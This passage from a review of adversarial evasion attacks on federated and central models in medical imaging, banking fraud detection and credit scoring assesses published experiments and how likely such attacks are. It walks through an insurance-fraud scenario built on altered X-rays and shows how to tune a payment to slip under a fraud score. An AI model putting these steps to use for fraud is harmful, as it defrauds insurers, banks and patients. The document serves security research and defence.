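1. The machine takes the X-ray. It could also store a hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that anyone could later check whether the file had changed. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this. A hash can't reveal tampering that happened before the machine recorded the image, such as a patch stuck to a camera lens. Ordinary compression also changes the hash, so the insurer would need the original file.
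2. The employee exports the X-ray and runs PGD on the hospital's copy of the model until it reports a suspicious finding. Access logs might reveal the export. The attack might also fail if the insurer has a newer version of the model. Medical software changes slowly, however: as recently as 2013, most US hospitals were using a diagnosis coding system published in 1978.
3. The hospital sends the file to the insurer. Conversion or compression could weaken the alteration, but the employee can test this beforehand. X-rays also have standard positions and exposures, so the alteration doesn't have to survive changes in angle or lighting.
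4. The insurer checks that the X-ray belongs to the patient. This could catch an employee who submitted another patient's X-ray, because such images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The altered X-ray passes because it is still the patient's own.
5. The insurer's model reports a suspicious finding. If payment is automatic, the attack has succeeded.
6. If a radiologist reviews the X-ray, the model's alarming answer won't match a normal-looking image. A careful attacker would therefore start with a borderline X-ray, on which specialists might disagree anyway.
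7. The CT scan and biopsy find nothing. One such result is unremarkable, but the insurer might notice a hospital whose suspicious X-rays rarely lead to a diagnosis.

Research on federated learning more often assumes that the victim is another hospital, whose model might miss a tumour on an altered scan. Automatic payment doesn't matter in this case, and the radiologist is the main safeguard. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a specialist may easily catch an attack that only adds invisible noise, because the model's answer no longer fits what the image shows. A radiologist can also compare the scan with the patient's history and earlier images.

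To test alterations that are harder to catch, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones, then gave the altered images to a centrally trained model. The alterations reversed 69.1% of the model's correct answers. The most dangerous change, removing a cancer, worked in 42 of 44 cases. Five breast-imaging specialists who were asked which images were real spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered ones.

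Those detection rates may not match everyday practice. Radiologists don't normally look for forgeries, which would make them less likely to notice one, but they usually have the patient's history, which the specialists in the test lacked. Training radiologists to spot forgeries may not be simple. After viewing 100 real mammograms next to their altered versions, two of the five specialists became worse at recognising real ones.

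The mammogram attack also differs from the evasion attacks described so far. If someone erases a tumour from a mammogram, "no cancer" is the correct reading of the altered picture. Even a perfectly robust model would give that answer, so adversarial training would not help, but a hash stored when the machine took the image would reveal the change.

### Attacks on centrally trained medical models

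Medical models are easy to fool even without federation. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three models centrally on public data. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three started from the same ResNet-50 network, pretrained on ordinary photographs.

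The researchers attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.02 under the maximum norm. They made the adversarial examples either on the target itself or on a surrogate, which was a separately trained network of the same design. The table gives the target's accuracy:

| Images | Unaltered | Attacker has the weights | Attacker has a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
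| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Mole | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

These figures show roughly how much a participant in a medical federation would gain over an outsider. Having the weights made almost no difference for retinas but lowered accuracy by a further 15 percentage points for X-rays and 38 for moles. The surrogate was a good one because it had the same design as the target. A real outsider might have to guess the design, though Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical image models adapt one of a few public networks.

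The researchers also made visible patches that work on any image. Patches made with access to the model's weights reduced accuracy to 0.3% or less on all three tasks, and patches made on a surrogate model reduced it to between 1% and 10%. Pasting in part of a real image of the wrong class left accuracy between 68% and 92%. An eye doctor could stick such a patch to a camera lens and make a third party's model classify every retina as diseased, though a person who looked at the photographs would see the patch.

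### Three simulated hospitals

Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, placed the attacker inside a federation. Three simulated participants, each with differently distributed data, trained with FedAvg for 50 rounds. Two tasks were to detect tumours in brain MRI scans, meningioma in one and glioma in the other. The third was to detect cancer in microscope images of lymph-node tissue.

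The participants took turns as the attacker. Each trained honestly, then used PGD to alter 100 of its own test images per task and used them to attack the other participants' models. The models differed because training added random noise to the weights to protect patients' privacy. Darzi and colleagues believe this noise made the other participants' models somewhat harder to fool than the attacker's own, but they don't consider it a reliable defence.

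In a follow-up, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (2023), the same team let the attacker prepare during training. In each of the last ten rounds, the attacker used the newly received global model to improve a stored pattern of noise. After training, it added this pattern to the images and took a single gradient step. The attack success rates, averaged over the participants, were:

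| Task | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | Stored noise and one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma (MRI) | 84% | 28% | 33% | 64% |
| Glioma (MRI) | 62% | 52% | 64% | 71% |
| Lymph-node pathology | 77% | 61% | 82% | 91% |

The final attack took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per batch of images, compared with 7 to 11 seconds for 40 steps of PGD. This saving is of limited value because the attacker has already done most of the computation during training, and a fraudster could easily wait 11 seconds. In the experiment, the attacker used the same test images in every round. A real attacker would need to have the images before training ended, or hope the stored noise also worked on new ones.

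The higher success rates would matter more if the comparison did not put ordinary PGD at a disadvantage. The budget was 0.05 and the step size 0.001, so 20 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.02 from its starting point, and 40 steps by at most 0.04. Ordinary PGD therefore could not use the full budget, which probably explains why doubling the steps helped so much. The stored noise could have used the whole budget before the final step. Darzi and colleagues found in a separate test that a step size of 0.005 worked best, and a fair comparison would have used it. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much the earlier rounds add to what the final weights give the attacker.

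As in Telila and colleagues' study, the success rates include changes to answers that were already wrong. With the stored noise, 91% of the pathology labels changed, although the model had been right on only 77% of unaltered images. If it was about as accurate on the attacked images before the noise was added, the attack turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 68% of them and, because the task has only two labels, corrected wrong answers on at least 14%. For glioma, the same calculation puts the share of right answers turned wrong at 32% to 62% of images, so the 71% in the table considerably overstates the harm.

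For fraud, a measure much like Li and colleagues' transfer rate is more informative, because an attacker can test altered images on the hospital's own copy of the model and send only those that succeed. A single false claim needs only one image that works. By that measure, ordinary PGD fooled the other participants' models between 75% and 84% of the time, and the stored noise raised this only slightly, to between 82% and 87%.

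The models were far from clinical quality. The network had six convolutional layers, and each task had about 1,400 to 2,200 images, each about 100 pixels wide. The glioma detector was wrong on 38% of ordinary images, which would make it useless to a hospital. Better models wouldn't necessarily be safer, since Finlayson and colleagues' larger and more accurate networks failed completely when the attacker had the weights.

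Darzi and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make attacks harder by using varied data and not enforcing uniform preprocessing. They acknowledge that this may make the shared model less accurate. It would also weaken one of the main reasons for joining a federation, which is to get a model that works equally well on every member's scans.

### Larger models and more kinds of image

Fime and colleagues used a much larger network. Their five participants adapted CLIP, a public OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to three datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images. The images show organs in CT scans, colorectal tissue under the microscope, and kidney cells. In the main experiments, the participants left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. As in the NCI network, most of the model is public,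 so a participant's only advantage was access to the classifier.

The table gives the FedAvg model's accuracy under PGD. An asterisk marks a combination of images and budget for which Fime and colleagues' own measure classes the changes as visible:

| Images | Unaltered | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | 90% | 77% | 64% | 49%* |
| Colorectal tissue | 85% | 38% | 20% | 12%* |
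| Kidney cells | 59% | 4% | 0.4%* | 0%* |

Fime and colleagues measure visibility by structural similarity, which equals 1 for two identical images, and treat any change that scores below 0.85 as visible. All the images altered with the largest budget score between 0.64 and 0.75, so their changes are visible by this standard. The results for the smallest budget are therefore the most relevant where a person might look at the image. Where nobody looks, as in automatic claims processing, the results for visible attacks are also relevant.

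The kidney-cell results are alarming even at the smallest budget, but the model was already wrong on 41% of the unaltered cells. The organ results probably make the model look safer than it is. PGD ran for ten steps of 0.0006, so it could move a pixel by only 0.006 from its starting point, although the budget was 0.01. FGSM, normally the weaker attack, uses the whole budget in one step and cut accuracy on organs to 66%. A participant who ran PGD for longer would probably do more damage than either attack did.

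**Defences at prediction time.** Fime and colleagues tested two defences that act on each incoming image without changing the trained model. The first, Test-Time Counter-Attack, slightly alters a suspicious image to push it away from where the attacker put it. On organ images under the weakest PGD attack, this defence cut FedAvg's accuracy from 77% to 21%, a far larger loss than the attack itself caused. On colorectal tissue, it raised accuracy by 6 and 10 percentage points under the two larger attack budgets.

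With the same defence, FedAvg's accuracy on kidney cells was 32.07% under all four types of attack and at all three strengths. A model that gave every cell the same label would produce this pattern if 32.07% of the test cells had that label. That accuracy would be an improvement on 4%, but the labels would give a doctor no information about a patient.

The second defence, CLIPure, adjusts CLIP's internal representation of an image to make it more like a normal image's. Under PGD, its effect on FedAvg's accuracy ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 7, with no change on kidney cells. Running the model with CLIPure took 1.8 times as long as running it without a defence. Neither defence would make a federated model safe enough to approve payments without supervision.

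When the participants trained all of CLIP on the organ images, FedAvg went from the most accurate method under attack to the least accurate. FedBN, which keeps each participant's normalisation layers private, was now the most accurate, with 96% accuracy under the weakest PGD attack and 89% under the strongest.

FedBN's 89% is unlikely to reflect real robustness, because the model had no adversarial training and undefended networks almost always fail when an attacker has the weights. The attack may have failed to find a change to the image that would fool the model, which can happen when a model's gradients are uninformative. Running PGD for longer, or attacking with images made on another model, would help show whether the robustness is real. Until then, a hospital shouldn't choose FedBN for its security.

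### Whether an attack spreads through the federation

An altered scan doesn't change the weights of a model that has finished training, so the server has nothing to average and pass on to other hospitals. Fime and colleagues write that perturbations at one participant propagate through aggregation and damage the shared model, but their evasion tests can't show this because those tests attack finished models. Two hospitals may both misread the same scan because their models share a weakness, but a hospital that never receives the scan is unaffected.

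To test for spread, researchers would need to have one participant train on altered images and then examine the other participants' models. Fime and colleagues ran a broadly similar experiment, using a backdoor attack. With FedAvg, the trigger worked on 71% of organ images and almost all images of the other two kinds. But the models' accuracy on ordinary images was only 33%, 19% and 32%, so any hospital that tested its model would have noticed a problem.

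Even those success rates are doubtful evidence that the backdoor spread. On kidney cells, the trigger also worked 100% of the time with FedPer. In Fime and colleagues' version of FedPer, the encoder stays fixed and each participant does not share its classifier, so the server has no newly trained weights to combine and aggregation could not have spread a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary cells was again 32.07%, so the model was probably giving every cell the same label, which happened to be the attacker's target.

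Evasion harms whoever relies on the model's answer for a particular altered scan, so a hospital could stop it with checks at the scanner, in the image archive and at the point of decision.

### The missing comparison with central training

None of these experiments shows whether federated training makes medical models easier to fool. Finlayson and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues trained only central models. Fime and colleagues trained only federated ones, as did Darzi and colleagues in both of their papers. In their first paper, Darzi and colleagues noted that medical imaging lacked a comparison of the two. In their follow-up, they concluded that findings from central models might not carry over to federated ones, but they didn't test a central model there either.

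Comparing results across the studies doesn't show how federated training affects a medical model's exposure to attack. When the attacker had the weights, PGD reduced Finlayson and colleagues' central models to 0% accuracy, while Fime and colleagues' FedAvg model kept 77% on organs but only 4% on kidney cells. The kind of image made more difference than federated training did in any of Li and colleagues' direct comparisons on ordinary photographs. A fair medical test would train one model on pooled scans and another on the same scans divided among hospitals, then attack both with the same budget and enough steps to use it. It would count only the scans that both models had classified correctly before the attack.

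## What is at stake in banking and insurance

Banks in several countries have tested a shared fraud model, so far only on artificial payments. Swift is a cooperative that runs the messaging network connecting more than 11,500 financial institutions. Swift (2025) reported on a federated trial with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. The model was trained on ten million artificial transactions and was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift didn't publish the detection rates in its announcement, so "twice as effective" could mean detecting 80% of known frauds instead of 40%, or 2% instead of 1%.

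Artificial payments are a weak test of security because the frauds in them don't adapt to the model. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions but does not appear to have published any results from it. In a separate part of the trial, which Swift doesn't describe as federated learning, banks checked intelligence on suspicious accounts with each other, which could help expose criminal networks.

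Swift also has a live AI service, Payment Controls, which is easy to confuse with the federated pilot. According to GTR's *Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots*, Swift planned to train the Payment Controls model centrally, on its own historical data. A Swift spokesperson told GTR that one aim of the federated pilot was to make sure nobody could extract data from the trained models. This would protect against privacy attacks, but a model with that protection can still be easy to evade.

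In credit scoring and insurance, the partners often hold different information about the same customers, so they need vertical federation. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, say that both fields are increasingly adopting it, and that real systems usually have two participants and at most four.

### What a fraudster can change

An attacker can change any pixel of an image by a small amount and still have an image. Most such changes to a payment or a loan application produce a record that could not exist. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, list four kinds of rule that an altered record has to satisfy:

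- **Immutability.** The attacker cannot change some fields at all, such as a date of birth.
- **Boundaries.** Each field has a lowest and a highest possible value.
- **Type.** Some fields are whole numbers, and others are categories with nothing in between.
- **Relationships.** Fields have to agree with each other. In the credit example in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), for instance, an applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

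If $\Omega$ stands for all these rules, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \text{ satisfies } \Omega$$

Researchers often leave out the hardest constraint, which is keeping the relationships between fields consistent. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that studies enforced this constraint less often than any other, in 28 cases. Only 13 studies enforced it along with the rules about types and unchangeable fields.

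Attacks on fraud detection are also limited by their cost to the attacker. A fraudster who lowers a payment to evade detection steals less, whereas changing a pixel in an image is free. A budget such as $\epsilon$ limits the size of a change but does not account for this cost.

Suppose a fraudster has taken over a customer's bank account and wants to send €900 at night. Two payments totalling €1,200 have already left the account that day. The bank scores each payment with an invented formula and blocks it if the score is above 1.5:

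$$s = 0.5a + 0.4t + 0.2n + 0.3d - 0.02m$$

Here $a$ is the amount of this payment and $t$ is the total sent in the past 24 hours, including this payment, both in thousands of euros. The number of payments in that time is $n$, $d$ is 1 at night and 0 by day, and $m$ is the age of the account in months.

| Field | Original | Can the fraudster change it? | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €900 | Yes | €680 |
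| Time | Night | Yes, but only to day | Day |
| Total in 24 hours | €2,100 | Only by changing the amount | €1,880 |
| Payments in 24 hours | 3 | No, two have already left | 3 |
| Age of account | 10 months | No | 10 months |
| **Score** | **1.99** | | **1.49** |

FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.4$ would lower the score to 1.42, but the record would show 2.6 payments, made at a time that is 60% night, from an account that had suddenly aged by 12 days. The constrained attack changes only the amount and the time, and recalculates the total. It gets the payment through, but the fraudster gives up €220. A second daytime payment can't recover that money, because a fourth payment raises $n$. It would score 1.55, and the bank would block it.

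Simonetto and colleagues automate this with a version of PGD. They give each rule a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. The attack then follows the gradient of

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

where $\omega_i$ is one of the rules. After each step, a repair operation recalculates any field that the others determine, as with the 24-hour total above. If this fails, a slower genetic search takes over. It tries many altered records, keeps the most promising and varies them further. The search needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees.

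### Attacks on credit models

Simonetto and colleagues tested their attack on loan data from Lending Club, an American lender, using five kinds of neural network. The models were trained centrally, and the attacker had full access to them. The researchers attacked only applications that the model should reject, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. An altered record that broke any rule counted as a failure for the attacker. The table shows the percentage of these applications that each model still rejected:

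| Network | Unaltered | Earlier constrained attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 |

The earlier attack, also a constrained form of PGD, had no effect on any of the five networks. A lender that tested its model only with that attack would have concluded that the rules of a loan application protect it. Under the same rules, the new attack got almost every application past three of the networks. It differed mainly in adapting its step size, repairing records as it went and falling back on the genetic search.

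Adversarial training gave very uneven results. It raised the rejection rate under attack from 0% to 63% for RLN, but only from 2.4% to 10.4% for VIME. It failed for TabNet, which then accepted every bad application, even unaltered ones.

These figures don't show how many bad loans a real applicant could obtain. The budget doesn't distinguish between fields that an applicant can misstate on a form and those that a lender takes from a credit bureau. Some changes, such as paying off a debt or asking for a smaller sum, would also make the loan safer, so accepting the changed application may be correct.

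### Attacks on fraud models

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a fraud model trained centrally on a public dataset of European card payments from 2013. The dataset has 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The model was a logistic regression, a linear model like the banks' filter in the background section. Before the attack, it caught 92% of frauds, though only 17% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. After an FGSM attack with $\epsilon = 2.2$, it caught 56% of frauds.

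A fraudster probably could not do this. To protect cardholders, the publishers of the data replaced most of the original fields with 28 abstract ones, each a mixture of the originals. The attack changed each of the 28 by 2.2. In one example, it also reduced the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and made the payment 2.2 seconds later. Nobody can tell which real payment, if any, would produce such a record.

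A second problem with the result is that the model still caught 56% of frauds however far Fok and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ above 2.2. FGSM lowers the score of a linear model in proportion to $\epsilon$, so a large enough $\epsilon$ should get every fraud through. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may push a payment too far from its original distribution, but something in the set-up, such as a cap on the field values, probably stopped the attack early. The experiment therefore shows that the attack works on the numbers in a fraud dataset, but the 56% figure isn't a reliable measure of the model's robustness.

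In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) divided the fields of a transaction according to what a card thief can see and change. The thief controls some fields, such as the amount; knows others but can't change them, such as details of the card; and can't see the rest, such as past payments on the card and at the terminal. The thief also doesn't know the model's weights. Every attempt is a real fraud, and the only feedback is whether the payment goes through.

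Their attack uses reinforcement learning. A small network generates values for the fields the thief controls, receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if not, and adjusts the next values accordingly. Because failed attempts can get a card blocked, the researchers included every attempt, from the first onward, in the average success rate.

They tested it against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network. Both were central models, trained on artificial transactions of which half were fraudulent. A simple rule also blocked payments with extreme values. The table gives the share of frauds that succeeded:

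| History outside the thief's control | Random forest, first 300 | Random forest, first 4,000 | Neural network, first 300 | Neural network, first 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Terminal | 12% | 53% | 64% | 91% |
| Card | 32% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| Card and terminal | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

The bottom row is the most realistic case for a thief with a stolen card. The choice of model makes a large difference in this case, although both models caught just over 80% of ordinary frauds. The random forest already missed 18% of those, so a success rate of 28% after 4,000 attempts is a modest gain for the thief. Against the neural network, the thief succeeded four times out of five within the first 300 attempts.

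The random forest did worse on the European card data that Fok and colleagues used. With three quarters of the fields outside the thief's control, 64% to 69% of the first 4,000 frauds got past the forest, compared with 96% for the neural network. The researchers had to choose the controllable fields at random, because the abstract fields have no known meaning. The hidden history may protect a random forest much less on real data, or the random choice may have included fields that no thief could control.

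Lunghi and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, mimicry, in which the thief copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments. When the thief could see neither history, mimicry succeeded 26% of the time against the random forest and 33% against the neural network. It worked about as well with 1,000 genuine payments as with the whole training set, so access to a bank's large store of customer records would add little to this kind of attack. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, confirmed that mimicry was feasible on real data from one of Italy's largest banks. In that study, as Lunghi and colleagues describe it, the attacker first has to infect the customer's device to see past payments, which is much harder than stealing a card.

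### What this means for a federated bank model

No published experiment appears to test evasion against a horizontally federated fraud or credit model, the kind used in Swift's trial. The closest federated tests used other kinds of data, such as the electricity readings in Telila and colleagues' study. *FedDef* (2022) covers network intrusion detection. In that study, the attacker reconstructs other participants' training data from the updates they share, then alters malicious traffic to get past the detector.

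A bank in an ordinary federation could mount Simonetto and colleagues' attack. The attack needs the model's weights, the rules for a valid record and an application to alter, all of which the bank has, and it runs the same way however the developers trained the model. Because the experiments used centrally trained models, they don't show how often the attack would succeed against a federated one, or whether federation makes a model easier or harder to fool.

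Access to the weights would help a fraudster more than it would help most attackers of image models. Lunghi and colleagues assume that card thieves don't have the weights, because they keep changing and stealing them often would take too much effort. Their thief therefore has to learn by committing frauds, and has cards blocked in the process. Someone with a copy of the model could make the same 4,000 attempts on a laptop before using the first card. One leaked copy could also be used for thousands of frauds, so obtaining it might be worth the effort.

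The copied weights wouldn't reveal the histories of another bank's customers. A thief with a stolen card would still have to guess the fields based on the cardholder's history, perhaps by looking for a payment that would pass under most plausible histories. The weights are most dangerous when the fraudster opened the account or recruited its owner, because the fraudster then knows the account's history and can calculate the whole record in advance.

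### When each party supplies part of the input

In vertical federation, a dishonest participant can attack simply by altering its own part of the input. Take a bank and a financial technology company that jointly predict whether a customer is a good credit risk, as in Pang and colleagues' example. In the simplest system, a prediction runs like this:

1. The two agree on which customer to assess.
2. Each multiplies its own fields by its own weights and adds up the results.
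3. A coordinator adds the two sums, converts the total into a probability and returns the answer to both.

Suppose a total above zero means good credit. The bank's part ranges from -2 for its worst customers to 1 for its best, and the company's part is normally between -1 and 1. A customer with -1.5 from the bank and 0.2 from the company has a total of -1.3 and is refused. If the company altered its fields to contribute 1.6, the total would be 0.1 and the customer would be approved. If it contributed 2.5, every customer of the bank would be approved, and the bank's records would no longer affect the answer.

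Pang and colleagues call an input of that last kind an adversarial dominating input. To measure it, they combine one input from the attacker, $x_A^*$, with each of $n$ inputs from the other party, and count how often the model $F$ gives the label the attacker wants:

$$r(x_A^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_A^*, x_B^i) = l_{\text{target}}\big]$$

The input counts as dominating if $r$ is at least 95%, or 99% in a stricter version. The researchers proved that such inputs exist in common vertical systems. This is unsurprising for the simple system above, since a large enough number will outweigh anything the bank contributes. It is more useful to know whether realistic values can dominate.

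They tested this on 30,000 records of credit card customers who did or didn't default, with 13 fields for the attacker and 10 for the other party. Here the federated system itself was under attack. The attacker could change each field only within a limit based on how much that field varies in ordinary data. The table shows how many of the attacker's inputs reached the 95% threshold:

| Attacker's input | Share that dominated |
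|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 25.0% |
| FGSM adversarial example | 13.0% |
| Random values from the normal range | 52.7% |
| Dominating input, other party's model unknown | 54.1% |
| Dominating input, other party's model known | 87.6% |

A realistic attacker doesn't know the other party's model, and the attack's 54.1% success rate in that case is barely better than that of random values on this measure. Pang and colleagues point out, however, that random values don't let the attacker choose the answer. Even ordinary records dominate a quarter of the time, which suggests that the model often gives the same answer whatever the second party contributes. The effect is clearer at the stricter threshold, where the attack succeeded for 41.1% of inputs without knowledge of the other model, while 2.1% of ordinary records dominated. For a lender, the most useful figure would be how often the attack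 turned a refusal into an approval, but neither threshold measures that.

To estimate the gradients, the attacker needs to see how the joint answer changes with the other party's data. Pang and colleagues propose that it conspire with a few customers, who give the bank prepared records and tell the attacker what is in them. On the credit data, the attacker did not need these customers. An attacker who knew only the range of the bank's fields, and invented 20 records within it, succeeded 54.0% of the time.

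An attacker here faces much weaker limits than a card thief does. Pang and colleagues' method keeps each field within its limit but doesn't check that the fields agree with each other, so some altered records may be impossible. The bank can't easily notice, because vertical federation is meant to hide the company's fields from it. A check would have to run on the company's side or on the intermediate results. The researchers built a detector that uses the intermediate results, and it was 72% accurate on equal numbers of dominating and normal inputs. It had to learn from examples already labelled as attacks, which a bank may not have.

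Adversarial training did not consistently help. On the credit data, the success rate of the attack with full knowledge rose from 87.6% to 96.0% at the lower threshold and fell from 52.6% to 40.8% at the stricter one. Retraining on the dominating inputs worked better on two image datasets, removing 64% of the inputs already found on one and 94% on the other. But this retraining works by giving the other party more influence over the answer, which could make it easier for that party to misuse its own inputs.

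A partner may mount an attack to collect more fees rather than to get bad loans approved. Partners in such systems are often paid for each prediction according to how much their data contributed. A company whose inputs dominate appears to have done all the work and collects most of the fee, even if every customer is honest.

Insurance could face the same problem. An insurer might, for example, set car premiums jointly with a company that records how people drive. An employee of that company could sell reckless customers records that show careful driving, and the insurer would see only a joint score that looked normal. Pang and colleagues did not test insurance data, so their credit results are only a guide to what might happen.

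### Why fraud differs from medicine

Banks constantly deal with people who profit when a fraud model is wrong, while hospitals rarely face anyone who profits from a wrong diagnosis by a model. A single error by a fraud model usually does less harm, because a bank can refund a stolen payment but a hospital can't give back the months lost to a missed tumour. Still, the frauds add up. Swift cites an estimate that financial crime cost the industry $485 billion in 2023, though nobody knows how much of that depended on fooling a model.

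Fewer people check the models' answers, too. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) notes that fraud teams can investigate only a limited number of payments before the money leaves. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a fraudulent payment needs to look normal only to the software, not to a person. Simonetto and colleagues disagree, citing work with a major bank in which manual checks could still stop an attack. Both can be right, because a card payment has to clear in seconds while a loan officer may have days to read an application.

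Banks retrain their fraud models as customers and criminals change their habits, but most attacks were developed against static systems, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023). Lunghi and colleagues also kept their models fixed through all 4,000 frauds. After retraining, a pattern that an outsider has learned can quickly stop working. Retraining offers much less protection against a current member of the federation, who receives the new weights too.

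Retraining also depends on knowing which payments were fraudulent. A bank usually learns of a fraud its model missed only when the customer complains, which may take weeks. Meanwhile, the model may train on the payment as if it were legitimate. In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Ventura studied how criminals could exploit this by slipping frauds into the data a bank uses to retrain its model.

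Federation can make this delay more costly, because a payment pattern that passes at one bank may pass at every bank running the same model before the first customer complains. It can also reduce losses, because once one bank has labelled the fraud, its next update can train the shared model to recognise it, and the other banks benefit without first losing money to it.

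## How likely the attack is among known institutions

The experiments assume that an attacker exists and will take the risk. There are good reasons to doubt this in a federation of a few hospitals or banks.

### Why an attack seems unlikely

The members of a cross-silo federation choose each other. Huang and colleagues point out that these organisations start the training themselves, know their partners and sign binding agreements. They judged security "a less major issue" there than among phones, because adversaries are less likely to compromise an organisation and because experiments had found that poisoning has little effect in such federations.

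Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) ran those experiments for *Back to the Drawing Board*, but they dismissed model poisoning between institutions without testing it. They argued that an outsider would have to break into a bank with professionally maintained software and stay there throughout training. For an attack from within, several members would have to break their contracts together, or one would have to hack another and risk prosecution.

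They did test data poisoning by the members' own customers or patients. A small share of these people supplied mislabelled records, each contributing 100 times as much data as the average person. The attack had no effect on the shared model's accuracy, even when the server used a plain average. This was true whether the dishonest customers were spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few.

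Organisations that distrust each other may never form a federation. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning projects. The interviewees described trust between the parties as one obstacle to deployment, and legal contracts and a central coordinator as remedies. Existing federations are therefore probably those whose members had the most reason to trust each other.

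Attackers also have easier options than computing an adversarial example. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook stops spam. Its system looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and finally at the content. The neural networks that researchers usually attack are mostly in this last layer. A spammer normally can't tell which layer blocked them, so even a perfect attack on the content model may achieve nothing.

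Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He argued that, for a criminal, computing the alteration is easy compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. He asked why a company should give priority to adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

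Real evasion attacks exist, but most known ones are crude. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector. Of the 100 pages that looked like possible adversarial examples, 25 had the company's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 had a cropped image. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had used gradients, but they couldn't rule it out, because a finished page rarely shows how the phisher made it.

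Later papers reach similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes on working commercial systems. These attacks prove that a system is vulnerable, but not that any criminal wants to exploit it.

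There appears to be no public record of an evasion attack on a federated model outside research. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because few institutions have deployed these models. One of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees, who works for a platform company, said there were not yet many large-scale successes. Kuo and colleagues also found that industry shares little information with researchers, so an attack could happen without becoming public.

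Victims may not recognise an attack either. To a bank, a fraud that an attacker computed to evade its filter looks like any other fraud the filter missed. Few companies seem to be looking for such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning.

### Why the poisoning results don't settle the matter

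Shejwalkar and colleagues' results are good evidence about the attack they tested, which tried to lower a model's accuracy across the board, but they did not test backdoors or evasion. Their poisoning failed because the honest majority diluted the bad records during training. That dilution does not protect against evasion, because the attacker alters an input after training has finished.

Even for poisoning, the results may not carry over to a small federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues' explanation depends on many honest institutions outweighing a few compromised ones. If members are weighted equally, one compromised institution has 2% of the weight in the average in a federation of 50, but 25% in a federation of four, the size of the Cancer AI Alliance.

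Their argument that model poisoning is unlikely is even less reassuring about evasion. They contrast poisoning with ordinary data breaches, which are short and let the intruder steal information but not change the infrastructure. Stealing information is enough for evasion, because an intruder who copies the model file in one night can leave and compute adversarial examples elsewhere.

### Who the contracts leave out

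A contract binds the institutions that sign it, but even if they are honest, an employee, a former employee or an intruder may misuse the model. A bank may be able to dismiss and sue an engineer who steals the model, but only if it discovers the theft.

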